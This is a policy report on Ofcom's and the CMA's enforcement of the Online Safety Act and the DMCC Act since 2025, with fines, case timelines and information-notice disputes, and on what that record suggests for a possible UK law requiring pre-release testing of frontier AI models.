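# How Ofcom and the CMA have enforced new UK digital laws, and what this suggests for frontier AI testing

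## What can Ofcom and the CMA enforce, and what would a frontier AI testing law add?

The Online Safety Act 2023 and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave two existing UK regulators large new powers over digital companies. Ofcom, which also regulates broadcasting, telecoms and post, enforces the Online Safety Act. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which already reviewed mergers and pursued cartels, enforces the 2024 Act. The main powers took effect during 2025. Each regulator can now fine a large company up to a tenth of its worldwide revenue without first winning a case in court.

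Britain has no comparable law for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them only when developers agree. In autumn 2026, parliamentary committees pressed ministers to legislate on AI. If Parliament made testing compulsory, the closest domestic evidence of how enforcement might go would be Ofcom and the CMA's record since 2025. That record concerns social networks, pornography sites and driving schools, so anything it suggests about AI developers is inference.

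### The two Acts and their start dates

The Online Safety Act places duties on the provider of a service, meaning the company or person legally responsible for it. The Act covers services where users come across one another's content (social networks, forums, image boards), search engines, and sites that publish pornography. More than 100,000 companies fall within Ofcom's remit, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold*.

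The illegal content duties concern how a provider runs its service, and Ofcom does not rule on individual posts. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of two image board services* (2026), the provider of a service that carries users' content must assess the risk of illegal content, keep a record of the assessment, take proportionate measures against the risks, and give people a way to report content and to complain. It can adopt the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice or find its own. A provider with no recorded risk assessment is in breach whatever its users have posted, and this should be comparatively easy to prove.

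Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from harmful material. For pornography, the Act requires highly effective age assurance, meaning checks intended to establish whether a user is an adult. Sites that publish their own pornography came under an age-check duty some months before other services did.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act gives the CMA two quite different kinds of power. Its consumer provisions allow the CMA to punish traders for practices such as drip pricing, in which a trader adds an unavoidable charge late in a purchase. Its digital markets provisions allow the CMA to designate a very large technology company as having strategic market status in a particular activity, and then write binding rules, called conduct requirements, for that company alone.

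| Duty or power | Regulator | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Digital markets powers (strategic market status) | CMA | 1 January 2025 |
| Age checks by publishers of pornography | Ofcom | 17 January 2025 |
| Illegal content duties | Ofcom | 17 March 2025 |
| Direct enforcement of consumer law | CMA | 6 April 2025 |
| Children's safety duties | Ofcom | 25 July 2025 |

These dates matter when judging how quickly the regulators have acted, because neither can use the new penalties against conduct that ended before the relevant power began. The first consumer case to end in a CMA fine concerned conduct from April to December 2025, and the CMA's power to impose that fine also began in April 2025.

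### The stages of an Ofcom case

Ofcom often tries to resolve a concern before it opens a formal case. GRC Report describes warning letters, meetings and requests for information, any of which can produce change faster than an investigation. When choosing between them, Ofcom considers how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the apparent failure looks deliberate, and how good the evidence is. Ofcom concedes that direct engagement works only with companies that are willing to engage and then keep their promises.

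The first tool with legal force is usually the information notice, a demand for documents, data or answers by a deadline. Ofcom can send one before or during an investigation. Failure to answer is itself a breach, with the same maximum fine as a breach of the safety duties, so Ofcom can fine a provider for not answering even if it has not yet reached a view about the provider's service. Ofcom can also carry out audits, interview people, and obtain a skilled person report, in which an independent expert examines how a service is dealing with a particular compliance problem.

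If the concern persists, Ofcom opens an investigation and normally announces it. On 6 March 2026, for example, it opened one into the provider of two image boards. In the announcement, Ofcom identified the sections of the Act at issue, which cover risk assessment, safety measures, content reporting and complaints. It withheld the names of the provider and the services because of the nature of the services. At this stage, Ofcom is gathering and analysing evidence and has made no finding against anyone.

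If the evidence points to a breach, Ofcom issues a provisional notice of contravention, a formal statement that it has reasonable grounds to believe the provider broke the law. The Act guarantees the provider a chance to reply in full before Ofcom decides, so Ofcom cannot skip this stage to save time, even if the provider has ignored every previous letter.

If Ofcom still finds a breach, it ends the case with a confirmation decision. This can impose a fine, steps the provider must take, and a daily penalty for as long as the provider fails to comply. The provider can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court.

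Ofcom's maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue (as defined in the rules), whichever is greater. Above £180 million in qualifying revenue, the maximum rises with revenue, so a provider with £10 billion could be fined up to £1 billion. Below £180 million, the maximum stays at £18 million, which is eighteen times the annual revenue of a site that earns £1 million a year. Ofcom has to keep any fine proportionate, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a small provider will owe.

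A fine may achieve little against a provider that has decided not to pay or comply. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order third parties, such as payment companies, advertisers or internet service providers, to withdraw from a service or block it in the UK. These orders are called business disruption measures, and only a court can grant them.

### The stages of a CMA consumer case

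Before April 2025, the CMA could investigate a trader for breaking consumer law but had to ask a court to decide the case. The court could order the trader to stop and, in some cases, to compensate customers, but it could not impose a civil fine for the original breach. A trader with good lawyers therefore had reason to contest the case, because the proceedings might take a long time and losing would not bring a penalty for past conduct.

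The 2024 Act moved the decision from the court to the regulator. *Hidden fees, real consequences*, by the law firm White & Case, explains that the CMA can now find the breach, fine the business, and order "enhanced consumer measures", which may include refunds or letting customers out of a contract early. The business can still appeal against the CMA's decision in court.

The CMA's process resembles Ofcom's. The CMA collects evidence, using its own information notices where necessary. If it believes the business has broken the law, it sends a provisional infringement notice with its reasons, and the business can reply. The CMA then closes the case or issues a final infringement notice, which sets out the breach and any fine or refunds. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of the group's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is much the same as Ofcom's maximum for big companies but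 far lower for small ones, because the fixed part of Ofcom's maximum is sixty times as large.

A business can also end the case early in two ways. It can offer undertakings, which are promises to change its practices. If the CMA accepts them, the business admits nothing. Or it can settle, which requires it to admit the infringement and give up its right to appeal against the final infringement notice, as DLA Piper's *The AA agrees a fine in the first CMA consumer protection enforcement* (2026) explains. In return, it receives a discount of up to 40% on the fine.

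The first case to end in a fine was settled. On 17 November 2025 the CMA opened an investigation into the company behind the AA and BSM driving schools, which had left a compulsory £3 booking fee out of the prices that learners first saw online. The company co-operated and admitted the breach. The CMA reduced the fine by 40%, from £7 million to £4.2 million, and ordered about £760,000 in refunds. It issued the final infringement notice on 15 April 2026, 149 days after opening the case.

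That is quick for the CMA, whose investigations of cartels and other anti-competitive conduct often last two or three years, even when the company settles. But the Act sets no deadline for a consumer case, only a general duty to act quickly, and DLA Piper rightly cautions against drawing much from a single settled case. Anyone could also establish the facts in this case by going through the booking pages and watching for the fee, whereas most questions about the safety of an AI model will be harder to answer.

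### How the UK tests frontier AI models in December 2026

The government founded AISI in November 2023, at the time of the first international AI safety summit. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), says it now has over a hundred technical experts. They examine what frontier models can do and how people might misuse them, where possible before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits this pre-release work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and notes that several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software.

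All of this depends on companies' consent, because AISI has no legal power to make them share a model. Giving it that power would take legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, stresses that AISI "is not a regulator". The report warns that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that developers will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

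The arrangement had already failed once that autumn. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The Trump administration then reversed itself, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Access resumed after 17 days, and no British official had the legal power to restore it sooner.

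### The delayed AI bill

Labour won the 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, the government has not introduced an AI bill.

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described the current law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. In the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, asked for a single AI regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement". The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress for people whom AI systems harm, so a bill on those lines could pass without requiring any pre-release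 tests. Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to the question of testing when it listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the chairs of the Commons select committees that humans must keep control of AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails for the compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. The statement also offered companies AISI's expertise for evaluating their models, but did not mention an AI bill. When the committee chairs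 asked about one, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and there is still no timetable. The target for the compact is a summit in November 2027, although Burnham accepted that governments might have to put some safeguards in place sooner.

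Ministers have avoided ruling out a bill. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the business committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in a speech the next month he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Neither statement commits the government to compulsory testing.

### What a testing law would have to compel

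In that October speech Narayan recalled Britain's early factory laws, which achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI has roughly the opposite problem, because it has experts but no legal powers. A law that supplied those powers would have to make developers hand over information and give testers access to their models, and might also have to make developers wait before releasing them.

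The most familiar of these demands is for information. A testing body would need to know which models a developer is preparing, what the developer's own safety tests found, and what has gone wrong so far. Ofcom and the CMA already require companies to provide this type of information through information notices, and Parliament could copy those powers with little change. The business committee's call for mandatory incident reporting goes further, because developers would have to report incidents without being asked.

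Access to a model is harder to define than compliance with an information notice, which a company satisfies by delivering complete and accurate documents. Testers need a working model for days or weeks, enough computing capacity to run it, and often help from the developer's engineers. They may also want a version without its usual safeguards, to find out what the model can do without them. A company could formally comply on each of these points and still give testers too little, and a regulator would then have to prove that the access was inadequate. The closest existing tools are Ofcom's audits, skilled person reports and power to require a provider to let officials watch a system or a test remotely. According to the Liaison Committee's transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham suggested a more intrusive approach to the select committee chairs, in which independent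 experts might be "embedded within the AI labs".

A duty to wait before release would be the largest departure from what Ofcom and the CMA do now. The Online Safety Act requires a provider to redo its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service, but the provider does not need Ofcom's approval to go ahead. The CMA's consumer cases concern things a business has already done. Government policy on AI also tends to apply after release. According to a ministerial answer of 28 September in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most AI systems are a matter for existing regulators "at the point of use", which comes after any pre-release test. The business committee wants developers to produce safety evidence before release, and wants someone to have the power to restrict or halt deployment.

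Parliament could require testing but let developers release a model while AISI was still examining it. That would be easier to enforce and would cost companies less. It would also lose much of the benefit of testing early, above all for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and cannot take back. If the law instead made developers wait, the regulator would have to act within days or weeks of a refusal. The driving school case took 149 days even though the company admitted everything, whereas Anthropic's two refusals in 2026 came within a month of each other.

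## Whom has Ofcom fined, how much and how quickly?

By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act. Only two of the providers had paid, a total of £135,000. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee. There are more fines than providers because Ofcom usually sets a separate fine for each breach and can add daily penalties.

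Eight of the eleven cases came from one programme on age checks for pornography. The other three concern the forum 4chan, a file-sharing service called Im.ge and an online suicide forum. Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) puts 4chan's fines at £540,000 and the suicide forum's at £950,000. The one-off fines on all eleven providers total about £6.9 million, so daily penalties probably account for the rest.

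Ofcom has since fined four more pornography companies a total of £875,000 (Ferguson, *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies*, 30 November 2026). CaraComp's *Age Verification Laws* (2026) names them as Web Prime, Porntrex, Cyberitic and ZD Media, with Web Prime fined the most, £400,000. These fines bring the total to at least 15 providers and £7.8 million.

### The providers and their fines

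Most of the dates below come from Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025), a running log of the pornography cases. In every case except Im.ge's, the main breach was a failure to use highly effective age assurance. Dashes mark missing details.

| Provider | Service, and location where known | Opened | Provisional notice | Final decision | Fine for main breach | Fine over information notice |
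|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech | AI "nudify" site | April–June 2025 | 17 Sept 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | £50,000 | £5,000 |
| AVS Group | 18 pornography sites | 30 July 2025 | 13 Oct 2025 | 3 Dec 2025 | £1,000,000 | £50,000 |
| Im.ge | File-sharing service | – | – | Winter 2025–26 | £20,000 in all | – |
| Kick Online Entertainment | 1 pornography site | 30 July 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 11 Feb 2026 | £800,000 | £30,000 |
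| 8579 LLC | 4 pornography sites, US | 30 July 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 20 Feb 2026 | £1,350,000 | £50,000 |
| Youngtek Solutions | 4 pornography sites | 10 Sept 2025 | 11 Feb 2026 | 26 May 2026 | £500,000 | £100,000 |
| First Time Videos | 2 pornography sites | About June 2025 | 30 March 2026 | 19 June 2026 | £80,000 | None |
| Provider of Fapello | 1 pornography site, owner unknown | 19 Nov 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 9 July 2026 | £600,000 | £30,000 |
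| Provider of Xgroovy | 1 pornography site | 10 Sept 2025 | 16 June 2026 | 3 Sept 2026 | £700,000 | £30,000 |
| Web Prime | 5 pornography sites | 10 Sept 2025 | – | By 30 Nov 2026 | £400,000 in all | – |
| Cyberitic | 1 pornography site | 10 Sept 2025 | About 4 Sept 2026 | By 30 Nov 2026 | Part of £475,000 | – |
| ZD Media | 10 pornography sites | 10 Sept 2025 | About 4 Sept 2026 | By 30 Nov 2026 | Part of £475,000 | – |
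| Porntrex | 2 pornography sites | 19 Nov 2025 | – | By 30 Nov 2026 | Part of £475,000 | – |

The £475,000 is the combined total for Cyberitic, ZD Media and Porntrex.

Griffiths says that the vast majority of the smaller services Ofcom pursued first are overseas. The Christian Institute's *Ofcom fines porn company £1.35m over ‘child protection’ failures* describes 8579 LLC, which received the largest fine, as US-based. Ofcom also fined the provider of Fapello, but concedes in its published decision that it cannot identify that provider, according to Howse (2026), in *Porn sites get UK age-check compliance warning as watchdog details recent fine*.

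Ownership can also change during a case. On 11 February 2026, nine days before the final decision against 8579 LLC, Ofcom noticed that the terms of service on four of the company's sites now named a different provider, Reply Buzzer Ltd. Ofcom still fined 8579 LLC, but made no findings about two sites that might have changed hands before the provisional notice. It opened an investigation into Reply Buzzer on the day of the decision. By May, Reply Buzzer had failed to answer an information notice sent to it.

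### How long the cases took

For the eight pornography cases that ended by October 2026, the median time from opening to final decision was about seven months. Adding the four November fines raises the median to about ten months. Both figures count only cases that ended in a fine, so including any long investigations still open would raise them.

The fastest case was against AVS Group. Ofcom opened it on 30 July 2025, five days after the duty took effect for sites that carry users' uploads. It issued a provisional notice on 13 October (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications issued provisional notice of contravention to AVS Group Ltd*) and a final decision on 3 December. The case took 126 days, about three weeks less than the CMA's driving school case, even though AVS did not answer Ofcom's information notice.

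The slowest were the cases against Web Prime, Cyberitic and ZD Media, which took up to 446 days, or nearly 15 months. Before those, the longest were First Time Videos, at roughly a year, and Xgroovy, at 358 days. The time spent at each stage shows where the delay arose:

| Provider | Opening to provisional notice | Provisional notice to final decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVS Group | 75 days | 51 days | 126 days |
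| Kick Online | 112 days | 84 days | 196 days |
| 8579 LLC | 112 days | 93 days | 205 days |
| Fapello | 174 days | 58 days | 232 days |
| Youngtek | 154 days | 104 days | 258 days |
| Xgroovy | 279 days | 79 days | 358 days |
| Cyberitic and ZD Media | About 359 days | Up to 87 days | Up to 446 days |

Ofcom finishes a case two to four months after issuing a provisional notice. That includes the 20 working days, or about four weeks, that the provider has to respond. The stage before the notice varies far more, from eleven weeks to almost a year.

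Proving the main breach probably did not take most of that time, since an official can find out whether a site has any age check by visiting it from a UK connection. Administrative problems seem a likelier cause, at least in the Xgroovy case. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Xgroovy* (2025), Ofcom sent an information notice on 23 September 2025 and began investigating the lack of a reply in November. It dropped that line of inquiry after correspondence with the provider. On 30 March 2026 it sent the notice again, using updated contact details from the provider, and again got no answer. Ofcom issued the provisional notice in June, nearly nine months after the first request.

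Workload may be another reason. Between 30 July and 19 November 2025 Ofcom opened 15 investigations into pornography providers. The three from July that ended in fines took four to seven months, while the five from September took eight and a half to nearly fifteen. The Fapello investigation, opened in November, was an exception, taking under eight months.

These figures also leave out the time before an investigation opens and after it closes. First Time Videos received its fine 17 months after its duty to check ages began. Companies may also have time to pay after a final decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance* records that the company had until 1 April 2026 to pay, 245 days after the case opened.

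### How Ofcom chose its targets

On 16 January 2025, the day before the first age-check duty took effect, Ofcom started an enforcement programme on pornography sites without waiting for complaints about individual ones. Ofcom uses that term for examining one problem across a group of companies or a whole sector. On 17 January, it wrote to hundreds of providers that publish pornography, covering thousands of sites, and asked for their plans and timetables. In April it wrote to hundreds more that host users' uploads, whose age-check duty would start on 25 July.

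The letters helped Ofcom to work out, with little effort, which providers to investigate. Around 40 services initially replied with plans covering some 1,300 sites, and most of the largest publishers said they had age checks or would soon have them. Ofcom referred some of the services that had not replied to its enforcement team. The first two investigations, into Itai Tech and Score Internet Group, concerned providers that seemed to have done nothing.

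After the July deadline, Ofcom opened cases in batches. The first, on 30 July, covered five providers with 35 sites between them. Ofcom (2026) says it prioritised these sites by their user numbers. Five more investigations followed on 10 September and another five on 19 November. For both later batches, Ofcom considered the risk of harm, the number of users, and whether a site's audience had grown significantly since the deadline. In September it also singled out providers that had promised age checks but had none that Ofcom could find from the UK.

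Ofcom has good reason to look at traffic growth, because a pornography site that ignores the law may gain visitors from competitors that obey it. Someone who meets an age check on one site can easily switch to another without one. If Ofcom had looked only at the biggest sites in July, it might have missed those that were growing because they did not comply. Looking at growth also gives compliant companies some assurance that Ofcom will pursue rivals that take their users.

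Ofcom generally pursues the company rather than a single site. It added two sites to the 8579 LLC case after opening it, and later ordered both 8579 LLC and Kick Online to hand over complete lists of the pornography sites they run. Antoniou (2026), in *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement*, calls this "portfolio-level enforcement". The approach is sensible because, if Ofcom acted against one site at a time, a provider with several sites could send its users to another. One provider under investigation, for example, uses the name XXBrits on 14 domains.

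Ofcom has closed some investigations without a fine. The National Law Review notes that it closed the Score case after the company introduced age checks, even though the company had missed the January 2025 deadline. In November 2025 Ofcom closed a case against Trendio, which ran 11 sites, because the company had taken steps in good faith to comply by July. It closed another against Duplanto in March 2026. Duplanto had blocked UK visitors shortly after the duty began, and Ofcom decided the case was no longer a priority. Ofcom made no finding on whether Trendio or Duplanto had broken the law. By contrast, Ofcom had fined all five providers from the September batch by the end of November 2026.

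### AI services among the targets

Two of the companies Ofcom has investigated under the programme offer generative AI. Itai Tech ran a "nudify" site, which used AI to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nude images. Novi Ltd runs Joi.com, which Ofcom describes as a "Gen AI site". Ofcom opened the Novi case in the winter of 2025–26 and had not announced a decision by late May.

The two cases rest on different parts of the Act. Ofcom pursued Itai Tech under the duty on companies that publish their own pornography, and so treated the site's images as the provider's own content. In the Novi case, it is relying on the duty for services that carry users' content. It is also examining whether Novi failed to assess, and record in writing, whether children were likely to use the site.

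Both companies came to Ofcom's attention as providers of pornography, and their use of AI made little difference to what Ofcom had to prove. Ofcom had to establish that each site offered pornography and lacked a proper age check. It did not have to examine how a model was trained, what else it could do or whether it had adequate safeguards. The Itai Tech case therefore shows that Ofcom can apply an existing duty to a small AI company, but it involved none of the technical work that testing a frontier model would require.

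Itai Tech's response was also unusual among the early cases. The company blocked UK visitors soon after the investigation opened, eventually gave Ofcom the information it wanted, and paid the £55,000 it had been fined. Ofcom then closed the case but said it would keep monitoring the site.

### How Ofcom sets a fine

The Act caps fines and requires them to be proportionate, but gives little other guidance on their size. Ofcom's *Penalty guidelines*, which apply across its regulatory work, provide the detail. Their central objective is deterrence, so a fine should be large enough, given the seriousness of the breach, to give companies an effective incentive to comply. Ofcom considers the circumstances "in the round" instead of applying a tariff, and any measurable harm or profit from the breach is only one consideration.

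The law firm Slaughter and May lists the other main factors in its analysis of Ofcom's first four published decisions, including how long the breach lasted, whether the company tried to prevent it, whether the company acted deliberately or recklessly, its past record, and how far it co-operated. Ofcom also considers its fines in earlier cases but can depart from them.

The AVS decision of December 2025 shows how these factors work together. The potential harm was considerable because AVS ran 18 sites with millions of UK visitors a month (Ofcom, 2025). The breach began on 25 July and was still continuing on some sites 131 days later. Ofcom has said that it may impose higher penalties where a breach exposes children to harmful content, which the age-check duty exists to prevent.

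AVS had some age checks, but they were easy to defeat. According to Coast FM's *Porn provider fined £1m by Ofcom*, they did not test whether a live person was in front of the camera, so a user could hold up a photograph of someone else. Slaughter and May note that Ofcom treated the company's persistent failure to engage with it as an important aggravating factor. Earlier cases offered little guidance, since Ofcom had fined only 4chan (£20,000) and Itai Tech (£55,000).

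Ofcom fined AVS £1 million for the age-check failure and £50,000 for not answering the information notice. It gave AVS three days to put proper checks on its remaining sites, with a penalty of £1,000 for each day after that. A separate penalty of £300 a day applied until AVS supplied a full list of its sites. The first daily penalty would stop in March 2026 and the second in February 2026, so together they could add only about £118,000. After March, AVS would owe nothing more for continuing to break the law unless Ofcom took further action.

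The main fine was one-eighteenth of the £18 million that Ofcom can impose on even the smallest provider. The largest fine so far, £1.35 million for 8579 LLC, is 7.5% of that amount, and all 31 fines up to October 2026 total less than half of it. A fine's effect depends on the company's revenue, so these fines are not necessarily lenient. A £1 million fine could be devastating for a site with revenue of £2 million but trivial for one with £200 million. Ofcom (2026) said it had taken size and turnover into account when it fined First Time Videos £80,000.

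The length of the breach seems to have influenced the size of the fine, though not in strict proportion. Youngtek was fined £500,000 for a breach of 59 days, and Kick Online £800,000 for one of 157 days. 8579 LLC had been in breach for 210 days when it was fined £1.35 million. AVS was fined more than Kick Online for a shorter breach of 131 days, but it had 18 sites to Kick Online's one, and Kick Online had introduced an acceptable age check before the final decision. The four fines work out at about £5,000 to £8,500 per day of breach, but this is a rough guide at best because Ofcom does not calculate fines this way.

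Youngtek's case also shows that complying soon after an investigation opens does not guarantee a small fine. Its breach ended 12 days after Ofcom opened the case, yet Ofcom fined it ten times as much for the main breach as it fined Itai Tech. Slaughter and May think Itai Tech's early block on UK visitors was a key reason for its low fine. Differences in size or revenue may explain some of the gap, but a company would struggle to predict its own fine from these two cases.

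Very small services can face fines that are large for their audience. Im.ge had an estimated 855 UK users a month and 4chan had hundreds of thousands, yet Ofcom classed both as "small to medium" and initially fined each £20,000. Im.ge's fine was about £23 per monthly UK user, whereas AVS's £1 million fine was less than £1 per user. Ofcom justified the Im.ge fine by the gravity of the risk, as several child protection organisations had found child sexual abuse material on the service.

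### Did Ofcom start with the wrong companies?

The 11 providers that Ofcom had fined by October 2026 include AVS Group and 8579 LLC, but none runs a mainstream social network or search engine. Slaughter and May pointed out early in 2026 that no household-name platform had been fined, and suggested that this might partly explain why the fines were so far below the maximum. *Whacking moles* (2025), published by the anti-censorship website Melon Farmers when Ofcom announced its November targets, used its headline to make the blunter criticism that another site may appear for every one Ofcom deals with.

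Griffiths told the Lords committee that much of Ofcom's early enforcement had focused on smaller services because they posed specific risks of harm to people in the UK. He acknowledged that most of these services are overseas, which makes it harder to collect fines from them. He expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, and to have UK assets that Ofcom can pursue if they do not.

Ofcom's explanation is reasonable for most of the cases. An obscure company can still have a large audience, as AVS did, and children can find a site without knowing who owns it. Many of the largest pornography publishers had also told Ofcom that they were introducing age checks, so Ofcom had less reason to investigate them in the first months. The severity of the material is the only justification for acting against Im.ge, which had 855 monthly users.

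The "whacking moles" criticism is partly fair too, particularly after the transfer of 8579 LLC's sites to Reply Buzzer. But starting with larger companies would not have avoided that problem. Ofcom would still have had to deal with the smaller sites eventually, and in the meantime those sites could have drawn more users away from services that complied.

Because of this choice, the fines so far don't show how Ofcom would set a penalty for a large company whose maximum fine runs to hundreds of millions or billions of pounds. Ofcom now has the figures it would need to calculate those maximums, because it required large companies to report their qualifying worldwide revenue so that it could charge them regulatory fees. It has also begun to pursue larger companies, and in September 2026 it opened an investigation into Aylo, the owner of Pornhub (Ofcom, 2026).

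## What happens when a company ignores or contests a demand for information?

Ofcom could prove most of its pornography cases by visiting the websites. A regulator of frontier AI could not check a model this way before release, because nobody outside the company can see it. The regulator might not even know that the model exists. Without information from the developer, testers would not have a model to test, and the regulator would struggle to prove any other breach. A testing law would therefore rely on the information notice more than on any other power that Ofcom and the CMA already have.

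Many smaller companies have failed to answer these notices. Meta, TikTok and X instead asked the High Court to strike theirs down, and lost.

### How an unanswered notice becomes a fine

Section 100 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand any information it needs to do its online safety work or to decide whether to use its powers. Ofcom therefore does not have to suspect a breach first, and some of its notices are routine. In spring 2026 it sent such notices to 30 providers of 43 services and asked for more than 70 risk assessments, according to the legal news service Lexis+. The Act already required the providers to have these assessments.

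If a provider misses the deadline, Ofcom can open an investigation into the failure to reply or add the failure to an existing investigation. The case then follows Ofcom's usual stages, with the same maximum fine as for a breach of the safety duties. Any daily penalty stops when the provider answers or on a date Ofcom sets. Ignoring a notice can also be a criminal offence, but in the cases described here Ofcom used civil fines.

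The CMA's consumer powers are similar, but the maximum fines are lower. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, explains that the CMA can, without going to court first, fine a company for not answering, although the company can appeal to a court. The maximum fine is £30,000 or 1% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The CMA can also impose a daily penalty of up to £15,000 or 5% of daily turnover, whichever is higher. It cannot fine a company that had a "reasonable excuse" for not answering.

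The CMA could fine a company with revenue of £10 billion a fixed amount of up to £100 million, plus about £1.4 million for each further day without a response. Ofcom could fine the same company up to £1 billion. The difference is proportionally greater for small companies, where Ofcom's maximum of £18 million is 600 times the CMA's £30,000.

### Euro Car Parks

The CMA first used this power against Euro Car Parks, one of the UK's biggest private parking firms. Drivers had accused the company of unfairly demanding money for breaches of car park rules, according to Scottish Legal News' *UK car park operator fined £473,000*. The CMA wanted information to help decide whether to use its consumer protection powers. On 25 July 2025 it sent an information notice by tracked post, addressed to a director at the company's registered office, according to Rye's *CMA Impose First Fine for Non-compliance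 with Information Notice*.

Euro Car Parks did not reply for three months. In that time the CMA tried seven times to get the information, using registered post, hand delivery and emails to directors, according to DWF's *CMA fine Euro Car Parks*. The company began to engage only when the CMA said it was considering a fine. Gordons' *CMA fines Euro Car Parks for failure to comply with notice* (2026) reports that the company said it had believed the letters and emails were fraudulent.

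On 5 and 12 November the company argued that this was a reasonable excuse, and that the proposed fine was excessive and took no account of mitigating factors, according to the CMA's *Final enforcement notice*. The CMA rejected the excuse, and *CMA fines Euro car parks for non-compliance*, by the law firm Freeths, lists its reasons. The CMA had tried several methods of contact, its letters carried official branding, and its emails came from a government address. Euro Car Parks had never tried to check whether they were genuine. The company's suspicion was not absurd, since businesses do receive fake official letters, but it could have settled the matter in July by phoning the CMA.

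In December 2025 the CMA fined the company £473,000. CMS's *Car park operator gets a ticket* puts the fine at 75% of the maximum fixed penalty, which implies a maximum of about £631,000 and annual turnover of about £63 million. The CMA decided against a daily penalty because the company had by then taken significant steps to provide the information. The highest possible daily penalty for a company of this size was £15,000, so another 32 days without a response could have doubled the total fine.

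After seven reminders failed, the prospect of a fine got the company to answer. If the CMA had raised that prospect after the second or third attempt, it might have had its answers by September. A regulator with only weeks to test a model would have good reason to raise it that early.

Euro Car Parks then applied to the High Court for an injunction to keep its name out of the announcement, but the court refused after a hearing on 11 February 2026. The CMA announced the fine two days later, nearly seven months after it had sent the notice. Blake Morgan's *First consumer law procedural penalty issued by CMA* points out that the CMA had not yet opened an investigation into the company, let alone found that it had broken consumer law. The CMA also said in its press release that the penalty related only to the failure to respond. A company in that position might reasonably fear that the public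 would miss the distinction. Euro Car Parks' willingness to go to court suggests that it was at least as worried about publicity as about the money.

The company has also appealed against the decision and the fine. The appeal was still pending when CMS wrote about the case in early 2026.

### Small providers that did not answer Ofcom

Ofcom has encountered the same behaviour far more often. Of the eight pornography providers whose cases ended in fines by October 2026, all except First Time Videos were fined partly for failing to answer an information notice properly or on time. Ofcom also fined the forum 4chan for not answering.

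Most of these investigations began as inquiries into age checks. When the provider did not answer Ofcom's questions, Ofcom widened the investigation to include the failure to respond. This takes little extra effort, because Ofcom only has to show that it sent a valid notice and did not receive an adequate reply in time.

The seven fines for not answering ranged from £5,000 for Itai Tech to £100,000 for Youngtek and totalled £295,000, compared with £5 million for the same companies' age-check failures. Daily penalties in the early cases were between £100 and £300. AVS Group faced the £300 rate for only about two months, so continuing not to answer could have added no more than about £18,000 to its £50,000 fine.

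The size of the fine does not closely follow how unhelpful the provider was. Youngtek answered Ofcom after the deadline, according to LNB News' *Ofcom fines Youngtek Solutions £600,000 for UK Online Safety Act 2023 breaches* (2026). Xgroovy's provider never answered and was fined £30,000. The companies' sizes may explain the difference, but a provider comparing the two cases would see little reason to answer late rather than not at all.

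Ofcom still imposed the larger fine on these companies even though they did not respond, because it could see for itself that their age checks were missing or weak. But without their answers, it did not learn how far the problem extended, including the full list of sites that AVS ran.

The incentives would be different if only the company held the evidence of the main breach. A company that expected a fine of £1 million if it handed over its documents, and £50,000 if it did not, would save £950,000 by withholding them. Ofcom treats a failure to co-operate as a reason to increase the main fine, but this has no effect if it cannot impose a main fine. To remove the advantage, the penalty for withholding information has to be at least as large as the penalty for whatever the information would reveal. The Online Safety Act allows this, because the two maximums are the same. The CMA's fixed maximum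 for not answering is a tenth of its maximum for the underlying breach, so in some cases it would have to rely on daily penalties to make up the difference.

### Would fines of this size move a large company?

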